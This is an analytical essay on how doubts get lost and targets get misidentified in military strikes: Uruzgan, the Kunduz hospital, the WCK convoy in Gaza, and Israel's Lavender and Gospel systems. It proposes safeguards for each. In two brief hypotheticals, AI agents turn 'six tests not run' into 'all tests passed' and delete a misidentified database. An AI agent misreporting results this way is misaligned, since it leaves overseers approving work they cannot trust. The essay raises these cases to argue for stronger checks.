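A more experienced officer took over at Kandahar at 7:35. He needed 15 to 20 minutes to catch up and then sent for the lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan, who arrived shortly after 8:00. Cowan asked how far the vehicles were from the team, and a colleague measured 12.8 kilometres. Cowan said he saw no hostile act or intent, and recommended a show of force instead of an attack. The day officer's greater experience may have helped, but he also had an easier task, because the vehicles had been moving away for an hour by then.

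At 8:20 Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the higher headquarters at Bagram, phoned Kandahar and pressed for a strike. He thought the vehicles were getting closer to Khod, but he hadn't looked at a map and had missed the direction marker on the video. One of McHale's investigators later told an officer from Bagram that the vehicles had been about 5.5 kilometres from Khod at first and 15 kilometres away when the helicopters hit them.

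Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, the Kandahar commander, had been asleep until Benton's call. After hearing Cowan's advice, he agreed to a plan to send other helicopters to stop and search the vehicles. The captain at Khod knew nothing about the plan. He had heard fresh intelligence about Taliban groups joining up and believed the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes, though one of the helicopter pilots thought it would take them about three hours.

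The captain testified that between 8:20 and 8:30 he told Kandahar he was about to attack. The investigators found no record of the message, and the day officer insisted he would have stopped the strike if he had known. At 8:43 the air controller cleared the helicopters to fire, and they hit the vehicles within about three minutes.

### What McHale found, and the argument over blame

McHale's AR 15-6 investigation produced a file of more than 2,000 pages. His command's summary, *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (U.S. Forces Afghanistan, 2010), credits the captain with patience but says he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* quotes harsher findings from the investigation, which said that the Predator crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional",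 that the crew had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was harmless, and that the crew and the command posts had "wasted" the time the captain gained by waiting.

The command posts were also slow to admit the mistake. The drone video showed women and children at the scene, but according to Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians*, it was a surgeon treating survivors who reported the civilian casualties up the chain of command, about 12 hours later.

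McHale found that the strike was within the rules of engagement but violated the intent of a directive meant to limit civilian deaths. General Stanley McChrystal, the commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two. As an Army investigator, McHale couldn't recommend discipline for the Air Force crew, so he called for a separate Air Force investigation. The US Air Force (2010) acknowledged mistakes in a statement, but attributed the failings to both ground and air units and noted that its drone had not fired.

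One of McHale's team went through the transcript with the commander of the Predator squadron. He counted 19 passages that seemed to show a predisposition to confirm the vehicles as a good target, and 13 in which the crew had altered the screeners' assessments accordingly. These counts are one officer's reading, made after he knew who had died. They would be more informative alongside a count of the assessments that the crew passed on unchanged.

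The squadron commander answered that the crew had expressed their frustration only to one another, and that the pilot had kept it out of his radio calls. This is wrong, because "possible children" and "human shields" both went out over the radio, while the screener's warning did not. The commander also said, correctly, that the air controller was already "leaning extremely far forward" when the crew arrived. At 5:12, within minutes of the Predator's arrival, the air controller had radioed that they needed to destroy the vehicles and everyone associated with them.

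Gregory thinks the squadron commander and McHale's team were each partly right. Other people had already decided that the vehicles were hostile, and the crew adopted and strengthened this view. He argues that critics have put too much of the blame on the crew because most of them rely on one document, the transcript published for the Los Angeles Times as *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011). It covers the crew's conversations and radio traffic but leaves out what happened inside the command posts, which appears in the larger file that the Pentagon released after the American Civil Liberties Union went to court.

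Holder finds a different gap in McHale's report, which condemns the pilot for changing the screeners' words but hardly examines how the air controller recast children as potential combatants. The report even calls him "the most mature voice on the radio". Holder argues that everyone involved was trying to meet the conditions for a lawful strike rather than to find out who the passengers were. At 4:54 the air controller had said they would have to work on getting "enough to engage", and to people with that task, a child was an obstacle. This is close to the confirmation bias of the Kabul strike, but it suggests a different remedy, which is to give somebody the job of establishing who is in the vehicles.

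Gregory's case against blaming the crew alone is persuasive. If the crew had been perfectly neutral, the captain would have known about the children and the screener's warning, and that might have been enough to prevent the strike. But the helicopter crews would still have set off for an emergency that didn't exist, and Cowan's advice would still not have been passed on from Kandahar.

### Sending the original with the summary

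A sighting reported from Florida went through six handovers before it reached the captain. If the person at each handover passed on a qualification nine times out of ten, it would reach the captain about 53 percent of the time (0.9⁶). Careful people in a long chain can therefore lose nearly half the doubts, even if none of them wants a strike.

The simplest protection is to send the original assessment, unedited, with any summary. A commander in the field can't read a whole chat log, but an important report can be short, giving only who made it, when, and in what words. Anyone who disagrees should add their own view without changing the original. People relaying messages will still have to choose which ones to send, so commanders should list the subjects that must always be passed on. For a strike, these would include any sign of children and any sign that the target is leaving.

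Words for uncertainty should also have fixed meanings, and only the person who made an assessment should be able to change it. McChrystal approved standard terminology as part of the training changes after the strike. Numbers are even better when analysts can give them. The air controller would have learned much more from "aged 7 to 13" than from "adolescent".

Putting numbers on doubts can also make clear that "possible" is a stronger warning than it sounds. If each of two figures has a 70 percent chance of being a child, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one is a child is 91 percent (1 − 0.3 × 0.3). If the same blur could have misled the analysts about both, that chance is lower, but never below 70 percent. Analysts can't estimate such chances to the nearest percent, and a false "70" could mislead as badly as a vague word. It would be more honest to use a few broad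 bands, each with an agreed range.

### A direct line and the power to pause

The lead screener should have been able to speak to the captain or the air controller. But a captain in danger can't listen to a dozen analysts, and an Air Force lawyer had warned in 2008 that civilians who gave targeting information directly to pilots would violate the laws of war. A uniformed officer in Florida could have spoken for the team, using a direct line only when the analysts thought the crew had left out or changed something important.

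To know that, the analysts have to hear what the crew tells the people on the ground. If the screeners had been able to listen to the pilot's radio, they would have noticed that their warning was missing. A read-back would serve the same purpose. The air controller would repeat the assessment, and the analyst would confirm or correct it.

Hearing a doubt doesn't oblige a commander to wait, so a few named people should be able to impose a short pause. In this case they might have been the lead analyst's military supervisor, the senior officer on duty at Kandahar and the lawyer. A ten-minute pause would have added little risk. The vehicles were 12.8 kilometres from Khod and had rarely exceeded 10 miles an hour for much of the morning. Even if they had turned round and driven straight at Khod at that speed, they would still have been about 10 kilometres away when the pause ended. At twice the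 speed, they would have been more than seven kilometres away.

Petit worried that during a delay the vehicles might reach a compound, where the Americans could no longer easily stop them. The captain should therefore be able to override a pause, but only after hearing the reason for it. Troops under fire need an exemption, which should apply only when the ground commander confirms that someone is shooting at them. If a log entry were enough, the one reading "TIC" (troops in contact) would have cancelled the pause at Uruzgan by mistake.

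A call for a pause must also reach the people with the weapons in time. If an officer at Kandahar had to type a message to Nevada and wait for a pilot to relay it, a helicopter could easily fire before the message arrived. One agreed word on a radio channel that every crew monitors would be faster.

None of this helps if the person with the power to pause doesn't recognise a reason to use it. Command posts should put experienced officers on duty when the danger is greatest, which at Kandahar was before dawn. If a post has three senior officers, they can sleep at different times. An inexperienced officer on a quiet shift should have simple triggers for waking one of them, such as a report of children or a request for armed aircraft.

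### When software summarises software

AI systems increasingly work in chains, with one program summarising what another has found. A doubt can get lost in these chains, as it did between Florida and Khod, even if none of the programs is biased towards a particular outcome. Suppose a company tests a new version of its payment software. The testing tool reports that 412 tests passed and six didn't run because a server was down. An AI agent summarises this as "all completed tests passed". Another agent, writing the request for approval, shortens it to "all tests passed". The manager approves the release without knowing that the six tests of refunds never ran.

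The approval screen should take the numbers of tests passed, failed and not run directly from the testing tool, so that no agent can rewrite them. It should also link to the full results. A program shouldn't be able to change a status label set by an earlier one, for example from "precaution" to "emergency", without new evidence.

If a summarising agent has good grounds to think a warning is mistaken, it should attach its objection and leave the warning in place. For serious warnings, the program that raised them should be able to hold the release until a named person clears it. The company should reserve these holds for problems that would be difficult or impossible to reverse.

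Unlike a military chain of command, a chain of software is easy to test repeatedly. The company could insert 200 test warnings at the start and count how many reach the manager with their wording and numbers intact. Engineers should also insert harmless notices and count how many reach the manager as alarms, since the people relaying reports to the helicopters exaggerated the danger, even though those relaying messages from Florida played down the doubts.

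## Making the last check before acting: the Kunduz hospital and the aid convoy in Gaza

A check made in advance protects a building only if the people about to fire know they are aiming at it. On 3 October 2015, an American gunship destroyed a Doctors Without Borders trauma hospital in Kunduz, northern Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The hospital had been on the no-strike list for almost a year. On 1 April 2024, Israeli strikes in Gaza killed seven people working for the food charity World Central Kitchen, which had arranged their journey in detail with the Israeli military.

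People made both misidentifications. Neither investigation describes a machine-generated assessment of the target, although equipment problems made the gunship crew's mistake more likely.

### A gunship without a briefing

Major General William Hickman led the AR 15-6 investigation into the hospital strike. U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *Investigation Report of the Airstrike on the Medecins Sans Frontieres* (2016) contains his findings, with many exact times blacked out. His team could study the gunship's video and recordings of the crew's conversations.

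The Taliban had captured Kunduz five days before the strike. American Special Forces and Afghan troops fought their way back in and held a police compound. On the night of 2 October, another Afghan unit planned to retake a building belonging to the Afghan intelligence agency, about 500 metres from the Americans and out of their sight. The American commander wanted the gunship to support the operation.

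The gunship took off 69 minutes early because the aircraft already supporting the troops had used up its ammunition. The crew missed their briefing and left with little more than the troops' location, call sign and radio frequency. An officer emailed them material that showed where the hospital was, but a communications system on the plane failed and the email never arrived. Headquarters neither checked whether the crew had received it nor read them the location over the radio, which still worked.

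### From an open field to the wrong building

Near Kunduz, the crew avoided a threat from the ground by moving to a more distant orbit, which made their sensors less accurate. When they entered the coordinates of the intelligence building, the camera pointed at an open field 329 metres west of it. The camera operator looked for a more likely target and found a large compound, which was the hospital, about 300 metres from the field. A colleague then moved the target location in the fire-control system to the compound, saying "that's most likely what it is".

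The navigator told the air controller on the ground about the discrepancy and asked whether the crew had the right compound. The controller said yes 15 seconds later. According to the report's summary, he had consulted the ground commander, who had consulted the Afghans. None of them could see what the crew were looking at, and the crew didn't send the compound's coordinates. When the navigator reported nine men there, the controller answered that the Taliban held the compound and the men were hostile.

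The crew had their best chance to catch the mistake when the plane moved directly over the city. The camera operator re-entered the original coordinates, and this time the camera pointed at the intelligence building. He wanted the crew to be "100% sure" before they declared anyone hostile. The navigator said "Copy", but then told the controller that the coordinates led to an open field, which was true only of the earlier, less accurate reading. He asked for a description instead.

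The controller described an outer wall, several buildings and an arched gate on the north side. The gate was the most specific of these details, and it fitted the hospital better than the intended target, an intelligence building. The hospital had a covered gate on its north side, while the intelligence building's only vehicle gate was on the south. A crew member later wrote that "we knew with 100% certainty" which compound was the target. Before firing, the crew asked the controller to confirm that they should hit the large T-shaped building, and he agreed, although he had never seen it.

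Crootof blames confirmation bias for the Kunduz strike. This bias helps explain why people walking around a compound at night seemed hostile. But the camera operator noticed the evidence against the target and told his colleagues, and the crew had no rule requiring them to act on it.

Identifying the intended building correctly would have saved the hospital, but the strike would still have been improper. The ground commander said he believed the Afghan convoy was under fire near its objective, but the convoy was still about nine kilometres away and nobody was shooting at it. Hickman found that the strike broke the rules of engagement and that it was unreasonable to believe either building was a lawful target. U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan* nevertheless calls the intended target "insurgent-controlled".

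### A list that nobody compared

The military had added the hospital to the no-strike list on 28 October 2014. Four days before the strike, Doctors Without Borders sent the coordinates of its four sites in Kunduz to the American-led headquarters, and at least 35 people received the hospital's location by email. The planners of the Kunduz operation didn't consult the list.

The crew did send the target's coordinates to their headquarters, but only as a report, so they didn't need an answer before they fired.

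| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:07 | The crew radio the target's coordinates to headquarters, where nobody acknowledges or plots them |
| 2:08 | The gunship opens fire |
| 2:19 | The charity calls a US special operations headquarters |
| 2:25 or 2:33 | That headquarters realises the gunship is hitting the hospital; the report gives both times |
| 2:37 | The gunship fires its last round at the hospital |
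| 2:38 | The air controller tells the crew to stop |

After the charity's call, an officer at the special operations headquarters asked the crew for the target's coordinates and got them. The officer then asked them to confirm that they had not hit the "Kunduz Trauma Center to the south". The crew replied that all their fire had landed in and around the T-shaped building. That building was the trauma centre, but the reply sounded reassuring. The officer could have discovered the mistake by comparing the coordinates with the hospital's.

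The order to stop came so late that it made almost no difference. According to the report, the crew had finished firing at the hospital except for one round left in a jammed gun, and the order stopped them from firing that round.

### The charity's objections

Doctors Without Borders argued that the attack was a war crime. The Pentagon disagreed because it reserves that label for intentional acts (KPBS, 2016). The American commander in Afghanistan did conclude that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. The military issued reprimands and other administrative penalties but brought no criminal charges.

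The two sides also disagreed about how long the attack lasted and how many people died. The charity's inquiry put the attack at about an hour, while the gunship's recordings show 30 minutes of firing. The recordings are better evidence than the memories of people under attack. The charity's later count of 42 deaths is more complete than Hickman's figure of at least 30, which he reached while people were still identifying the dead. When the report came out, Doctors Without Borders (2016) said that many questions remained after seven months and that it would examine whether the American account answered them.

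Hickman's team thought a red cross, red crescent or large "H" on the roof might have prevented the strike. The roof had two of the charity's own flags instead. It is hard to know how much a standard symbol would have helped, since the gunship's sensors would have had to detect it at night. The hospital's position was already in the database, and using it did not depend on visibility.

### What the drone operators saw in Gaza

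Air Chief Marshal Mark Binskin, a former head of Australia's armed forces, wrote the Australian Government's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024). He interviewed Israeli officers and watched 90 minutes of unedited drone video, though without sound.

World Central Kitchen was moving food from a jetty to a warehouse. It had given an Israeli liaison office the planned route, the vehicles, and the names and photographs of the staff. The office passed the plan to Southern Command, the regional headquarters. Southern Command's main order dealt mostly with the jetty, and the convoy's movements were in an annex that it sent out separately some hours later. The details never reached the brigade watching the convoy or the brigade's drone operator.

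The charity's vehicles had logos on their roofs, but the drone operators couldn't see the logos in the dark. The charity preferred not to travel at night, but that evening it had to wait for Israeli permission to leave the jetty, and trucks that had finished loading at about 8:30 set off late.

On the way to the warehouse, a local guard on one of the trucks fired into the air. The brigade officer directing fire thought Hamas was hijacking the convoy. At the warehouse, the operators saw 15 to 20 people around the charity's vehicles, including two to four gunmen. The brigade staff classified the gunmen as Hamas and asked to attack the vehicles, but a higher command refused because the aid trucks were too close. The division commander also prohibited further strikes around humanitarian convoys that night.

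The group then split up. The guards, including the gunmen, drove north in their own vehicle, and the operators watched up to four armed men get out at another warehouse. The charity's three vehicles went west. A drone operator mistakenly thought he had seen a driver put a gun in one of them. The brigade staff decided that the situation had changed and that they could now attack the three vehicles, although the gunmen they had identified earlier were in the guards' vehicle.

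The attack lasted from 11:09 to 11:13. Survivors of the first strike ran to the second vehicle, and survivors of the second strike ran to the third. The Israeli rules required the brigade to identify the target again before each of the later strikes, but it didn't. Binskin thought one person probably died in the first strike and the other six in the next two.

### Where the Israeli and Australian accounts differ

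The Israeli military's fact-finding team finished its first inquiry in less than 72 hours. Binskin agreed with its central findings that the military had misidentified the aid workers, had not knowingly attacked them, and had broken its own procedures. He differed mainly over what the military had told the public.

Its statement of 5 April did not mention that the convoy plan had failed to reach the brigade, that the roof markings were invisible at night, or that the guards had driven off separately. It also did not distinguish between the first strike, which Israel attributed to misidentification, and the next two, which violated procedure. Someone trying to prevent a repeat might conclude from the statement that the operators only needed better eyesight or judgment, when they had also lacked the convoy plan, which their own headquarters held.

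The accounts also differ on when the military discovered the mistake. The military said it knew almost immediately, but Israeli personnel told Binskin they learned of it from social media after about an hour. The head of the fact-finding team suggested several times that the gunmen really were Hamas. Binskin could not rule out that the charity had unknowingly hired guards with links to Hamas, but the team's head confirmed that the brigade had identified them from the video alone.

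Binskin had no power to compel evidence, and a soundtrack might have shown how the officers justified the attack to one another. Wong and Hales report in *Family wants new probe into aid worker deaths in Israel* that the family of Zomi Frankcom, the Australian aid worker who died, called for a criminal investigation.

### Matching the target by an identifier

These strikes and many software failures share a fault that programmers call "time of check to time of use". A program checks one thing but acts on another because something has changed in between. Suppose a manager approves an AI agent's request to delete "the old test database". An hour later, a colleague gives that name to a database of live customer records, and the agent deletes it. The approval should have identified the database by a permanent number, and the software should have checked that number again just before the deletion.

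The natural way to identify a building is by its position. Suppose a city has 2,000 walled compounds, and one in 20 has several buildings and an arched gate to the north. A description with those details fits 100 compounds, while coordinates accurate to within 50 metres might fit one or two.

Software can reliably measure the distance between the coordinates a commander sent and the point where a gun is aimed. At Kunduz, it could have displayed "aiming point 400 metres from requested target". It could also have cancelled the approval as soon as someone moved the target location in the fire-control system.

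Coordinates can be wrong too. One mistyped digit may send an aircraft to the next street or the next town, so a person should also compare the description with what the camera shows. If the coordinates and the description disagree, the person should not automatically trust one over the other. This check would not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, where the coordinates matched an out-of-date record.

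Vehicles need a different identifier because they move. Tracking software could have numbered each vehicle outside the warehouse and attached the "gunmen" label only to the one the guards got into, so that the label stayed with that vehicle as it drove north. But tracking software can confuse two cars that pass close together or disappear behind a building, so a person should then check that each number is still on the right car. A person must also judge whether an object in a driver's hand is a gun.

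### Running the protected list again

Software can compare a position with a list of protected sites in well under a second, so it should run this check whenever the aiming point changes and again just before firing. At Kunduz, this would have required a current copy of the list on the plane or at a headquarters whose answer the crew had to wait for. If neither is available, the screen should display "not checked", because a busy crew could mistake a blank space for an all-clear.

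The comparison should use positions rather than names. The American database listed the hospital as "Kondoz Hospital (Kondoz) Spinzar", so someone who searched for "Doctors Without Borders" could have missed it. The list should also include the outline of each site, since a single point at the front gate might be 100 metres from the wards. A wide safety margin around each outline would catch more aiming errors, but in a crowded city it could trigger warnings for nearly every building.

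Software also can't find a site that nobody has entered on the no-strike list. Only the hospital, one of the charity's four sites in Kunduz, was on the list that night. The military added the other three on 23 October, almost three weeks after the strike.

A fixed list would not have protected the convoy. Binskin recommended marking aid vehicles so that they can be identified by day and night, and giving the military their live satellite positions. He acknowledged that sharing positions would require a high degree of trust. Someone could leak the positions to people who want to attack aid workers, and an armed group could put a copied beacon on its own truck. A beacon should therefore pause a strike while a person checks the beacon against the approved plan, but it should not protect the vehicle indefinitely.

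### Treating a mismatch as a stop

The gunship crew noticed the most important mismatch twice, first when the coordinates led to a field and again when they led to a different compound from the one they were targeting. Each time, the crew asked the controller for reassurance and carried on. A mismatch should block firing until someone has new evidence that resolves it.

How a reviewer asks for that evidence matters. "Confirm it is the T-shaped building" invites a yes from someone who can't see any building. Asking "What are the coordinates of the building you want us to hit?" would have made the controller supply something the crew could check. Software can require such an answer and compare it, but a person has to decide what to do if the answer is missing or makes no sense.

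The special operations headquarters also had a drone over Kunduz that could have checked the target, but it was watching a prison in the south of the city because headquarters had misunderstood which building the Afghans planned to take. Hickman's team thought that if another headquarters had been able to see the gunship's picture, someone there would probably have recognised the hospital.

Crews whose sensors may be 300 metres off should first take a more accurate reading and trust it over the earlier one, to avoid false mismatches. The Kunduz gunship crew took such a reading by flying overhead. It also had time to resolve the mismatch, because no troops near the target were under fire and the crew had recently refuelled and had watched the hospital for 68 minutes.

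The people on the ground were less able to notice problems. According to *'Fog of War' Led to Deadly Kunduz Hospital Strike* (2016), they had been fighting for five days, and the investigation named fatigue as a contributing cause. An automatic block would help most in these conditions, because it doesn't depend on an exhausted person deciding to be careful.

### Letting outsiders stop an attack

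The people inside the hospital knew about the mistake long before the military did. Their organisation reached a military officer by phone 11 minutes after the first shot, but almost two-thirds of the firing came after that call. If the officer had been able to order a pause, and the crew had stopped by 2:21, the attack would have lasted 13 minutes instead of 30.

Such a channel needs one phone number, answered at all hours by someone who can order every aircraft in the area to hold fire. That person should order the pause before looking for an explanation. Software could look up the caller's registered site, compare its location with every position under attack and send the hold to the right aircraft, but a person should decide whether firing resumes.

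An enemy might call the number to delay a strike. The military could give registered hospitals and charities a passcode and limit each pause to a few minutes unless the positions match. Troops under fire would again need an exemption. An armed group might still steal a passcode, but a false call would usually cause only a short delay.

In Gaza, the military tried to reach the charity, but that channel was also too slow. The brigade asked the liaison office about the gunmen. The office couldn't reach the convoy directly and eventually contacted the charity's headquarters in the United States, which sent a WhatsApp message to a worker at the warehouse. The worker replied that the guards had "fake guns". The messages seem to have continued after the strikes. A radio link to the convoy might have cleared up the confusion while the vehicles were still at the warehouse.

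The strikes were only about two minutes apart, so even a good emergency line would probably have been too slow once the attack began. The rule requiring a new identification for each vehicle was better suited to such short gaps. Software could enforce it by cancelling the approval after every shot, but a person would still have to look at the next vehicle and decide whether there was a reason to attack it.

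## Setting the pace and number of reviews: target lists in Gaza

Lavender and the Gospel are two software systems that the Israeli military has used in its search for targets in Gaza. No official investigation of either is public. Outsiders know about them mainly from anonymous officers who spoke to journalists, and the military disputes much of their account. The officers said that the software misidentified people and that reviewers approved its output in seconds. Reviewers of the target lists reportedly had thousands of people to check, whereas the crews at Kunduz and on the night of the convoy strikes had one group.

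The pressure for more targets began at the top of Israel's government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, retells a cabinet exchange that an Israeli newspaper published. The Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 killed about 1,200 people in Israel. About 48 hours into the war that followed, the chief of staff reported strikes on 1,500 targets, and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there weren't 5,000. The chief of staff replied that the army didn't have that many approved targets. By 10 November, the military said it had attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day.

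### How a person or building gets onto a list

Lavender reportedly gives nearly every resident of Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant. Woodcock and Rehak (2026) explain in *“Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system”* that it uses positive-unlabelled learning. Engineers first supply data about known militants, such as their phone contacts and movements. The software looks for features these militants share and scores everyone else by how closely they match those features. Officers then choose a threshold, and anyone who scores above it becomes a potential target.

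The commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit described a similar machine in a 2021 book, without naming Lavender. His examples of suspicious features included being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. A militant in hiding might do all three, but so might a teacher who has a cousin in Hamas and has had to replace a broken phone and leave a ruined street. War makes civilians change phones and move more often, so software trained on peacetime data could wrongly flag more of them.

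With this method, the training data include people labelled as militants but nobody labelled as a civilian, so the score measures how closely a person resembles the people labelled as militants. A score of 80 would mean an 80 percent chance of being a militant only if someone had checked that about 80 of every 100 people with that score were militants.

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, deals with buildings and other objects. Human Rights Watch (2024) lists tunnels and the family homes of suspected militants among the system's targets, and thinks it probably uses the same method as Lavender. A 2023 +972 Magazine report, as summarised by The Conversation, said the system generated targets "almost automatically". The Israel Defense Forces, or IDF (2024), instead describe it as a tool that suggests objects for an analyst to research.

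A third system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly alerts officers when a marked person's phone enters the family home. According to *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (Balmer, 2026), officers also described attacks made after a child's phone picked up the words "daddy's home". Neither signal identifies the man in the house, and a phone can be at home when its owner is out.

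### What the officers said and how the military answered

The most detailed account is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets. They said that in earlier wars the army had marked only senior militants for attack in their homes, after lengthy cross-checking. It now wanted to target every member of Hamas's military wing, and analysts couldn't research tens of thousands of people that way.

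About two weeks into the war, staff manually checked several hundred of Lavender's selections and judged 90 percent of them correct. After that, the officers said, the army let them adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name.

| Officers' claims in Abraham's article | The military's response |
|---|---|
| Lavender marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants | Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack |
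| Officers had to treat its output almost as an order | An analyst must examine each target independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it |
| One officer spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to check that the target was male | Neither system can be the sole basis for a target; the response gives no review times |
| About 10 percent of the people marked were mistakes | The tools reduce the risk of error; the response gives no error rate |
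| The army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant | Each strike needs its own assessment, and no directive ever authorised a fixed number |
| Some strikes hit a home when the target was out | The military assesses the results of its strikes and has reviewed hundreds of incidents |

Many of these responses describe the military's rules, while the officers describe what people did. Both could be accurate, because we can't tell from a rule requiring an independent examination how long the examinations took in October 2023.

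The IDF told The Guardian in 2024 that it did not use an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". This denial is harder to accept, because the head of the signals intelligence unit's AI centre had described such a tool in a 2023 lecture. The tool ranked people by their similarity to known militants, and he said his team would "determine the threshold". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool based on the same technology. In the lecture, he also stressed that people made the final decisions, which is close to the military's current position that AI has never "independently" selected a target.

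Shapiro (2026) reports in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the military also objects that the officers saw only the early intelligence work. This is a good reason to be cautious about their evidence on civilian casualty limits, which commanders and lawyers decided later. The objection is weaker for their evidence on misidentification. The military itself says that intelligence analysts identify targets, so these officers worked at the stage where such a mistake would begin.

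### What has emerged since

The main new evidence is *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham and Rachel Szor released in September 2026. They interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, according to +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026). Time Out (2026) describes one of them as the designer of the Lavender algorithm, who would probably know more about its accuracy than an ordinary user.

The film gives a higher error rate than the 10 percent reported earlier. International Cinephile Society's *Venice 2026 review* (2026) mentions an officer who says Lavender is wrong about 15 percent of the time, and Screen Daily says the film describes this rate as acceptable. If the list had 37,000 names, 10 percent would be 3,700 people and 15 percent would be 5,550. The two rates may come from different dates or thresholds.

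The film doesn't independently confirm the 2024 article, because Abraham worked on both and had already published some of the testimony. In *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film*, Ben Kimon (2026) sets out the military's rebuttal in seven points. The rebuttal repeats the military's earlier position on Lavender. The military's reviews of hundreds of incidents could help settle the dispute if they recorded how each target got onto a list and who checked it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly argued in 2024 that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the systems.

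Classified Israeli data imply that at least 83 percent of the Palestinians killed up to May 2025 were civilians, according to Common Dreams. This figure is not Lavender's error rate, because it includes people who died beside a correctly identified militant and people killed in attacks that didn't involve the software.

### How a 1 percent error rate produces mostly false alarms

Suppose that software screens one million people, 5,000 of whom belong to an armed group. It finds 90 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else.

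| | Members | Others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People screened | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |
| People flagged | 4,500 | 9,950 | 14,450 |

Only about 31 percent of the people flagged are members (4,500 of 14,450). The software wrongly flags just one non-member in 100, but non-members outnumber members 199 to 1.

The College of Policing, which issues guidance to British police, advises that live facial recognition should wrongly flag no more than about one passer-by in 1,000. At that rate, the software in the example would flag only 995 non-members, and 82 percent of the people flagged would be members. The other 18 percent would be flagged by mistake, which might be tolerable if police are going to ask their names but not if an air force is going to bomb their homes.

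The officers' 90 percent figure came from checking people Lavender had already selected, so the 31 percent in the example is not the share of militants on Lavender's list. If the check was sound, about nine in ten of the people marked at that time were militants.

But the check may not have been sound. Abraham reports that it measured "affiliation with Hamas", which also ran Gaza's government, and a source who worked with the data science team said the training data had included civil defence workers. If the people checking the sample used a definition as loose as the one in the training data, they would have counted an ambulance driver on the government payroll as correctly identified.

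The result also applied only to the threshold in use at the time. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". The software then sometimes picked out police officers and civil defence staff. Suppose a lower threshold in the example raises the share of members found from 90 to 95 percent, and the share of others wrongly flagged from 1 to 3 percent. The software would then flag another 250 members and 19,900 non-members, so only about one in 80 of the new names would be a member. Staff should therefore check a fresh sample whenever the threshold changes, and check the newly added names separately.

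They should also repeat the check when conditions change. Air Force Times describes an experimental US Air Force targeting tool that was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions in 2021, though its own confidence score was 90 percent. The general in charge blamed the training data.

B. defended the statistical approach because everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October, and he trusted the software more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That concern is reasonable, and a fair test would compare the software's mistakes with those of analysts under the same strain. But even if the software made fewer mistakes, a reviewer could still have caught some of them because they followed a pattern. According to Abraham's sources, Lavender wrongly flagged militants' relatives, police and civil defence workers, people with the same name and nickname as a militant,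 and people using a militant's old phone. A reviewer with a staff list and the phone's history could have checked for each of these errors.

### What fits into 20 seconds, 15 minutes or two hours

Suppose that reviewers have 24 hours to check 1,000 targets, about as many as US forces struck on the first day of the Iran war. Ten people working in parallel without breaks would have 14.4 minutes for each target (24 × 60 × 10 ÷ 1,000), and 50 people would have 72 minutes. To keep 10 or 50 people working around the clock in eight-hour shifts, the military would need 30 or 150 in total. If two people had to check each target separately, the same number of reviewers would have half as long for each check.

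| Time per target | What a reviewer can realistically check | Reviewers needed at once for 1,000 targets in 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The name, the score and the recorded sex | 1 |
| 15 minutes | Whether the evidence on file supports the score | 11 |
| Two hours | Some evidence that the software didn't use | 84 |

These rough estimates show how little a 20-second review can achieve. If 2,000 of the 9,950 non-members in the earlier example are women, a reviewer who rejects every woman will raise the share of members from 31 to 36 percent, but will still approve the 7,950 non-members who are men.

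In 15 minutes, a reviewer can open the messages behind the score, see when the phone last changed hands and search for someone else with the same name, but only if all of this evidence is already in the file. If the reviewer has to request the phone's history from another office, the time may run out before the answer arrives.

Two hours may be enough to ask an analyst who knows the neighbourhood, listen to a recent call or examine new pictures of the house. It is also long enough to write down an innocent explanation and look for evidence for it. But more time can't settle some questions. One of Abraham's sources asked whether a man who helps Hamas without a salary, or who left it years ago, is an operative. The military has to define membership before the reviews begin, or two careful reviewers could read the same file and reach opposite conclusions.

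### Letting the reviewers set the pace

The simplest safeguard is to let the number of reviewers limit the number of recommendations. If 50 reviewers are on duty around the clock and each case takes one of them two hours, they can check 600 cases a day, so the software should send them no more than 600. If it finds only 200 strong candidates one day, the reviewers should get 200, and nobody should lower the threshold to send them more. Someone outside the team that produces targets should have to approve any change to the threshold.

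This would slow an army down a lot. Reviewing 37,000 people for two hours each takes 74,000 hours, or about three months for 100 reviewers working eight hours a day. One of Abraham's sources argued that there is no time in war to investigate every target, and that only senior commanders were worth an officer's time. His argument is strongest when a militant is about to fire a rocket, and much weaker for the junior members whom another officer called "garbage targets" because they mattered so little to the fighting. At 15 minutes per person, the same 100 reviewers could finish the list in under 12 days.

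Ben Daniel raises the different problem that examining attacks one at a time reveals very little about their combined result. A reviewer who approves 100 names sees 100 separate decisions, so the commander who sets the threshold should have to sign an estimate of the total number of mistakes.

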